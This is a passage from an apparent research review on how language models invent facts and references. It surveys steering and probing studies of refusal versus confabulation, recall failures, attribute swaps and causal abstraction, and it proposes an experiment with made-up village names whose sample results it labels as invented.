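Llama's unsteered answer about "chlorokinase", a made-up protein, is easier to interpret. Llama described it as an enzyme in photosynthesis that turns carbon dioxide and a sugar compound into 3-phosphoglycerate. The reaction is real, but the enzyme rubisco carries it out. Kinases transfer phosphate groups, which this reaction doesn't do. Llama may have applied the general rule that names ending in "-ase" belong to enzymes, but it didn't follow the more specific rule for "-kinase". It seems to have gone from "chloro" to photosynthesis and then to a well-known reaction, which looks more like stored association than generalisation.

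For their main test, Ardoin and colleagues took a direction from the celebrity questions alone and used it to steer answers in the other categories too. A second language model, which agreed with human labels 95% of the time, checked each answer for inventions. Steering more strongly away from invention produced fewer inventions. Answers about real entities stayed mostly stable at moderate strengths, but at extreme strengths the model no longer recalled facts about them. The paper plots these effects as curves and doesn't give a single figure for their size. Steering also worked in two Qwen 2.5 models and in Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention heads, so a gate can't always work by changing attention.

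### Steering the first word of an answer

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested how much of an answer such a direction controls. Kazei put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. Kazei then trained a probe to tell wrong answers from refusals, added the probe's direction once, at the last token of the question, and let the model continue normally. The table gives results for 30 questions the model had answered wrongly and 30 it had refused. The strength of the push is measured relative to the average length of the activation, and negative values push away from refusal.

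| Original answer | Push | Opens like a refusal | Is a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| Refusal | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | −0.3 | 23% | 40% |
| Refusal | −1.2 | 0% | 17% |

Qwen's refusals usually begin with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". At a strength of 0.9, nearly all the answers that had been wrong began this way, but the model still went on to answer most of the questions. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by making the model start with those words, without changing its activations. The direction therefore seems to control the first word, with ordinary text prediction producing the rest of the answer.

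Pushing the model's internal states most strongly away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing refusals did not reveal hidden knowledge. Under the same push, 93% of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

Kazei also searched 32,768 latents for one that marks wrong answers in general and found only latents for topics and phrasing. In this model, answering seems to be the default and refusing needs an extra signal, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If so, invention may be the usual process of answering with the fact missing, with no special internal state of its own. But the search covered only one dictionary, which captured about half of the variation in these activations, so it could easily have missed such a state.

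The way the study was produced calls for some caution. Kazei is its only author. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the analysis code and the first draft, and Google's Gemini generated the questions and answers. An automated check of the 400 questions about recent events flagged 22 for wrong answers or false premises and another 43 as ambiguous. Such errors can cause a correct answer to be graded as wrong, or the reverse, but they can't cause either to be graded as a refusal, so they matter less for the results in the table. Qwen graded its own answers, although a Claude model's blind regrade of the steered answers agreed with Qwen's grades.

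### Early and late failures of recall

We still have to explain why a model fails to retrieve the right fact when the gate lets it answer. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They tested three models on about 80,000 prompts with a single correct answer, such as the country whose capital is Paris.

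One study used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer was among the top 1% of possible tokens in any layer when the model read the last token of the subject. If the answer never was, the study classed the error as an early failure, in which the model hadn't retrieved enough about the subject. If it was, the study classed the error as a late failure, in which the model had the answer available but didn't select it.

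| Model | Correct answers | Early failures (share of errors) | Late failures (share of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

They then used activation patching to find the components responsible. They measured how strongly a model preferred the false answer with

y = ln(p(false) / p(true))

y is the natural log of the false answer's probability divided by the true answer's. If those probabilities are 40% and 10%, y is ln 4, or about 1.4. If they are equal, y is 0. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name until the model preferred the true answer. They then exchanged internal states one at a time between the noisy and original runs to see how much each changed y. Blocks of neurons in the lower layers mattered most for early failures, and attention in the upper layers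 mattered most for late ones.

In this procedure, Yu and colleagues kept only the noise that happened to favour the true answer, but a model that gives the right answer after such noise hasn't necessarily recalled the fact. The patches may partly show where the noise helped produce the answer rather than where the model recalls the fact.

Late failures resemble the errors Cheang and colleagues called "associated", such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. Early failures mostly involve less well-known subjects, so a made-up reference attributed to an obscure author is more likely to start with one. Classifying a failure as early or late requires a correct answer to look for, so the method would suit a question about the title of someone's dissertation better than a request for ten references.

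### Facts a model has but can't reach

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, caused recall to fail and then tried to repair it. They fine-tuned three models on questions and answers, varying the share of facts that each model didn't already know. Models trained only on unknown facts answered far fewer new questions correctly than those trained only on known facts.

The researchers looked for latents whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased, and steered the worst models with one latent at a time. These are the accuracies for the best latent in each model:

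| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on unknown facts, then steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

Steering with a single latent restored 21% to 39% of the lost accuracy. For comparison, Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered with latents that showed no trend, which mostly lowered accuracy. Across the 12 main latents, 72% to 87% of the answers that steering corrected were ones that the model trained on known facts also got right. This suggests that the model still had many of the facts but could no longer retrieve them.

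Some of the gains may have another explanation. Many came from questions about countries, and one of the effective latents in Llama responds to geographic locations. Steering with it may have made the model more likely to name a common country. Some of those guesses would be right, and the better model would often have got the same questions right.

If the main interpretation is correct, a model may invent a title for an author even though it has stored a real one. The experiment doesn't show how the model would construct the invented title, because the models in it gave false facts about real entities.

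### Swapping one attribute of an author

To find out what an invented detail depends on, we need to change one attribute of the author inside the model and leave the rest alone. Let h be the activation at the end of one author's name and h′ the activation for another author. If the matrix P picks out the part of an activation that represents the field of study, the swapped activation is

h_new = h − Ph + Ph′

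Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, one each for field, country and career stage. If h is (1, 5, 2) and h′ is (4, 3, 7), replacing the field in h with the field in h′ gives (4, 5, 2). In a real model, each attribute is spread over many numbers, so researchers have to learn P from examples. RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, scores methods for learning P on whether the chosen attribute changes and the others stay the same. For example, if we replace Paris's country with Tokyo's, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but that people there speak French.

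We could apply this to a reference like the Williamson phantom. We would change the author's field from education to volcanology and have the model write the reference again. The predictions are different for each detail:

| Detail | Separate parts only | Stored parts and pairs | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | No reason to change | Changes to one on volcanoes | Changes to one on volcanoes |
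| Year | No reason to change | Changes if the field goes with certain years | Changes if the old year is impossible for the new journal |
| Volume | No reason to change | A number that often goes with the journal or the year | The number that the journal and year together imply |

A journal that changes with the field rules out only the crudest form of composition, because a model can store which journal goes with a field. The year is also a weak test. If the new field began in 2015 and the original reference was from 2009, both accounts predict a later year, since nearly every paper in the new field is recent.

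The volume number is more informative because it depends on both the journal and the year. Suppose the new journal has published one volume a year since 1976, and the training text covers it only up to 2020, when it reached volume 45. For an article from 2021, the rule gives 2021 − 1975 = 46. The training text includes no volume 46 of this journal, so stored pairs of year and volume would not lead the model to that number, but the rule would.

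The title could spoil the test, because it usually comes before the journal and may reveal the field. The experimenter should use the same neutral title, such as "A review of recent evidence", in both runs. The experimenter should also test the swap first on questions about real authors. If the model's answer about an author's field doesn't change, the swap has failed, and an unchanged journal wouldn't show whether the journal's name depends on the field. None of the steering and patching studies above ran such a test on an invented reference.

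### Pushes outside the normal range

Steering can push a model into states it never enters in ordinary use, so we may learn little from its response about how it normally works. Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as long as the activation. If an activation has length 1 and we add a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, the result has length √5, or about 2.24, and points 63 degrees away from the original. Models rescale their activations to a standard length before using them, so the original information falls to about 45% (1/2.24) of its former strength.

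Intervening on a model's internal state can produce an invented name that the model would not otherwise have written. In one example, Ferrando and colleagues asked a small Gemma model where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, and it answered Berlin. When they pushed its internal state moderately, it declined to answer. With the strongest pushes, it began to write about "Leo Barnhart", supposedly a professional soccer player.

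The best reply is to use small pushes and compare them with random ones of the same length. A push 0.3 times as long as the activation, at right angles to it, turns the activation by only 17 degrees and leaves the original information at 96% of its strength. At about that strength, Kazei's direction turned 30% of Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers into refusals, while two random directions turned 3% to 7%. In Qwen, random directions had no effect as long as the push was shorter than the activation. At a greater strength, one of them also removed some refusals.

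These controls are evidence that the gate exists, but they also show that large pushes can exaggerate its effect. In an earlier run on the same Gemma model, pushes at least six times as long as the activation turned up to 87% of wrong answers into refusals.

This objection applies less to attribute swaps because they use values from real activations. The swaps may still combine those values in unusual ways, such as pairing an education researcher's name with a volcanologist's field.

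### Directions that work but that the model doesn't use

Pushing an activation along a direction can also change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a model's refusals open with "As", and the score for "As" is the sum of two numbers in the activation, but the model normally refuses by raising only the first. Pushing along (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the score by the same amount, although the two directions are at right angles and the model uses only one. Kazei found three directions in Qwen, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, that each made most wrong answers open like refusals.

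In an even clearer case, Dimakopoulos and colleagues found that the most effective latent in Llama had become less active as the share of unknown facts in training increased. Lowering it further, rather than raising it again, gave the best result. The intervention improved the answers without undoing the damage from training, and the researchers accept that their steering doesn't establish how the forgetting happens.

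Random controls don't answer this objection, since they show that a direction is unusually effective, not that the model relies on it. They can also make a misleading result look convincing. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, switching off 200 SAE features affected refusals far more than switching off 200 random ones, but it also made the model invent more. When a language model checked the answers, the share of wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct answers had become rarer.

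Removing a direction to see whether the normal behaviour disappears is more informative. Ferrando and colleagues did this by altering Gemma's weights. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model relies on the unknown-entity direction. Removal isn't conclusive either, because it also erases anything else that overlaps with the direction.

Attribute swaps can also mislead if P is badly chosen, even though they only insert values that the model produced. Suppose the first number in an activation reflects the author's field but has no effect on the journal, while the second affects the journal but is 0 for every author. Let h be (0, 0) and h′ be (2, 0). If P projects onto the diagonal direction (1, 1), then Ph is (0, 0) and Ph′ is (1, 1), so the swapped activation is (1, 1). The second number was 0 for both authors but is now 1, so the journal may change even though the model never uses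 the field to choose it.

Copying the second author's whole activation would expose the error, because the second number would stay at 0 and the journal wouldn't change. If a partial swap changes the journal and a full swap doesn't, the experimenter should distrust the partial one.

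## How to design a test that separates the two accounts

Any single test, including a swap, can mislead an experimenter, because most results that fit one account also fit another. The table gives the predictions for an invented name whose last part follows from the earlier parts by a rule, as in the library labels. A dagger marks a prediction shared with another row in the same column.

| Source of the name | Dependence among parts (total correlation) | Unseen combinations | Influential training texts | Attribute swap |
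|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Only what stored pairs supply | Right as often as guessing† | Texts that share a part or a pair with the name | Last part takes no value in particular |
| Generalisation | More than pairs supply† | Right far more often than guessing | Texts that follow the rule, even if they share no parts with the name | Last part takes the value the rule implies |
| Misrecall | More than pairs supply† | Right as often as guessing† | Texts that contain one whole stored name† | Last part stays the same† |
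| Default name | More than pairs supply† | Right as often as guessing† | Texts that contain one whole stored name† | Last part stays the same† |

Testing a model on withheld combinations is the best single test for generalisation, but a failure leaves three possible explanations. None of the table's columns separates misrecall from a default name. An experimenter can tell these two apart by asking about many subjects, because only a misrecalled name changes with the subject.

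The predictions also assume that the last part can't be inferred from any stored pair. If it can, as when a journal is associated with a field, composition and generalisation both predict the right answer for an unseen combination and the same change after a swap.

### A made-up region with a naming rule

The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented. It needs a model whose training text anyone can search. One candidate is OLMo 2, which comes in versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the release includes the weights, all the training data, the code and thousands of training checkpoints. The search tool in *OLMoTrace* (2025) covers all 3.2 billion documents used to train the largest chat version. The newer model family in *Olmo 3* (2025) would also work if its data are as easy to search.

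1. Invent the names. Each village in a made-up region has a first word, a second word and one of five endings, numbered from 0 to 4: Crag, Holt, Fen, Mere and Reach. There are 40 first words and 40 second words, and a search confirms that none of them occurs in the model's training text.

2. Hide a rule. Put each first word at random into one of five equal groups, numbered from 0 to 4, and do the same with the second words. To get the number of the ending, add the two group numbers and subtract 5 if the sum is 5 or more. If Dorvel is in group 3 and Ansick in group 4, the sum is 7 and the ending is number 2, so the village is Dorvel Ansick Fen. The training text never mentions the groups.

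3. Withhold 200 of the 1,600 names, chosen so that each word loses one name with each ending. Every word still occurs with each ending seven times, so pairs of words favour no ending and a guess is right 20% of the time.

4. Add exceptions. Take two first words from different groups and one second word from each of the five groups, then exchange the two first words' endings in those names. This makes ten exceptions without changing how often any word occurs with any ending. Seven such exchanges make 70 exceptions, or 5% of the 1,400 training names.

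5. Write many short passages about each village and continue the model's training on them, mixed with ordinary text so that it keeps its other abilities.

6. Train a control model from the same starting point on the same passages, with the endings reassigned at random but still seven of each for every word. The control model gets the same words and the same pairs, equally often, but no rule.

The withheld names play the part of the green circle in Dasgupta and colleagues' test of rules against analogy.

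The experimenter then asks both models to name new villages and counts each distinct name once, so that a name a model repeats by default doesn't inflate the total. A new name that joins familiar pairs but has the wrong ending corresponds to 2-5-8, the invalid library label. The experimenter also gives each model the first two words of every withheld name and records the ending it adds.

Errors on the exceptions provide a further check. Each error is one of four wrong endings, including the one the rule implies. If the model gives that ending in far more than a quarter of its errors, it is probably applying the rule to names that broke it in training.

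If a model fails to follow the rule, it may be composing names from pairs, or it may have learned very little. A third model can tell these apart if its training data follows the rule but some names appear more often than others. For each first word, the experimenter picks one ending and includes the passages about the seven villages with that ending ten times as often as the rest. That ending then accounts for 70 of every 98 occurrences of the word, or 71%. If pairs determine the endings, about 142 of the 200 withheld names should get the favoured ending, whereas the rule assigns it to 40.

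These are examples of results that would favour each account, and of one that would decide nothing:

| Measurement | Favours generalisation | Favours composition | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training names recalled | 98% | 98% | 55% |
| Withheld names right, model trained on the rule (guessing: 40 of 200) | 164 | 43 | 51 |
| Control model, scored against the same answers (guessing: 40) | 41 | 39 | 44 |
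| Withheld names with the favoured ending, uneven frequencies (pairs: about 142; rule: 40) | 46 | 131 | 52 |
| Swaps that give the ending the rule implies (guessing: 40 of 200) | 150 | 42 | 47 |

In the last column, the gap between 51 and 44 is 7, which is less than the standard deviation of the difference between two models that guess (8). The model also hasn't learned the training names well, so the obvious next step would be more training. If the control model scored 160, the withheld endings must have leaked into its training text, because that model has no rule to learn.

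Even a clear result could depend on a lucky choice of words, because all 200 answers come from one model trained once. The experimenter should repeat the whole procedure with several random groupings.

The experimenter can also retrain the model instead of estimating influence. For the withheld name Dorvel Ansick Fen, the experimenter would scramble the endings of all village names that contain neither Dorvel nor Ansick, then train a new model. Pairs involving those two words would be unchanged, so a model that composes names should behave as before. A model that uses the rule should no longer be able to work out the ending, because it can't learn how the groups combine. Each name tested requires a new training run, so this is practical for only a few names.

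### When does a model implement a rule?

A score of 164 shows that the model's answers fit the rule, but the model could still be using several narrower rules, as in the library example. Causal abstraction is the formal standard for claiming that a model implements a particular algorithm.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a mechanism that computes each one. An alignment matches each variable in the algorithm with a separate part of the network and translates the activations there into values of that variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every intervention i that the alignment covers satisfies

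τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here τ maps the network's state to the algorithm's variables, and ω maps each intervention on the network to the matching intervention on the algorithm. Changing the network and then applying τ must give the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm.

The village algorithm has two intermediate variables, the group of the first word and the group of the second. Suppose the first word Sarrow is in group 1. If we run the algorithm on Dorvel Ansick but set the first group to Sarrow's, the sum is 1 + 4 = 5, so the ending is number 0, Crag. In the network, we copy the part of the activation that represents Sarrow's group into a run on Dorvel Ansick and check whether the model writes "Crag". This is an interchange intervention, like the attribute swap described earlier. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which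 the network and the algorithm give the same output. Exact abstraction requires 100%, but researchers usually accept approximate abstraction.

Distributed alignment search can find the part to copy by learning a rotation of the activation space after which swapping a few coordinates produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. If Sarrow Ansick Crag was in the training text, a model that had only memorised names would also write "Crag" once the swap made it treat Dorvel as Sarrow. The experimenter should therefore learn the rotation on training names and test it only on swaps that create withheld combinations, with one swap for each of the 200. The model should also still be able to repeat the word "Dorvel" after the swap, which would show that the swap changed the group but not the word.

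Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can align any network with any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly weighted language models that couldn't do the task. The village experiment should therefore search only over linear maps, and repeat the search on the control model.

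Linear maps reduce the risk but don't remove it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features* how a search can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether Pythia 1B wrote a singular or plural verb, although English has no such rule.

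They also found an apparent variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping it changed the answers as the algorithm predicted. But when they removed the two dimensions the search had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model probably wasn't relying on them.

The village experiment can include the same check. If the model uses the group variable, removing it should reduce the score on withheld names from 164 to about 40. A smaller drop would be harder to interpret, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also suggest checking whether the direction that separates the inputs is the one that changes the output. It is for a genuine variable, but in their spurious cases the two directions were at right angles.

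### How much do internal methods add?

Knowing a model's internal variables can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They located the variables the model used on ordinary inputs, then changed irrelevant details, such as the currency symbol or the language, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be correct.

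Their best method copies the variable from a new input into several inputs that the model already handles correctly, and checks whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. It did best in eight of ten unfamiliar settings. In one task, the model had to say whether a price fell within a range. When the currency symbol was changed, the method predicted whether the model's answers were correct with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for both the model's confidence and an ordinary probe.

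The method needs a known algorithm to test. It did no better than the model's confidence on familiar multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. Nobody knows the full algorithm models use to invent references, but the researcher wrote the rule in the village experiment, so the method could predict which withheld names the model will complete correctly. That would be stronger evidence than explaining the model's answers afterwards.

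*Pando*, a benchmark from April 2026, is less encouraging about internal methods. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. Other language models then received ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted its remaining decisions:

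| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

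The two gradient-based methods, simple gradients and relevance patching, estimate how much the decision would change if the model's representation of a fact changed slightly. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, these two methods added about three to five percentage points, and the other tools added nothing reliable. When the explanation was true, asking for it worked better than any tool. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores mostly depended on whether a fact affected the decision, while logit lens results, for example, mostly depended on which fact it was.

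*Pando* used one small model and didn't test swaps of a learned variable, so it provides little evidence about the swaps proposed here. It also measured prediction, and two mechanisms can make the same predictions. But the benefit of relevance patching was largest with three example decisions and shrank as examples were added. An experimenter who can test all 200 withheld names should therefore base the main conclusion on those answers and the control model, and use the internal methods to find out how the model produced the answers.

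### Closed models

Outsiders can't carry out most of this design on a closed model, whose weights and training data are private. They need the data to confirm that a combination was unseen or to search for a default name's origin, and they need the weights to swap or remove a variable or to calculate the influence of a training text. Open weights alone are not enough for the tests that need the data, and *OLMo* (2024) observes that developers often keep the training data private even when they release the model.

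Outsiders can still sample a closed model many times, measure how the parts of its inventions depend on one another, and spot recurring names. If the company allows fine-tuning, outsiders could also run the behavioural half of the village experiment, including the control.

Otherwise, they could put the village names in the prompt, but the partial-exposure test showed that transformers can treat examples in a prompt differently from those learned in training. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, also ran the test in the prompts of pretrained language models. A 70-billion-parameter model partly followed the rule, and a 1-billion-parameter version hardly did. Chan and colleagues didn't test how these models generalise from their training data, because that would have required control over the data. A closed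 model that works out the naming rule from a prompt may therefore still invent references in some other way.
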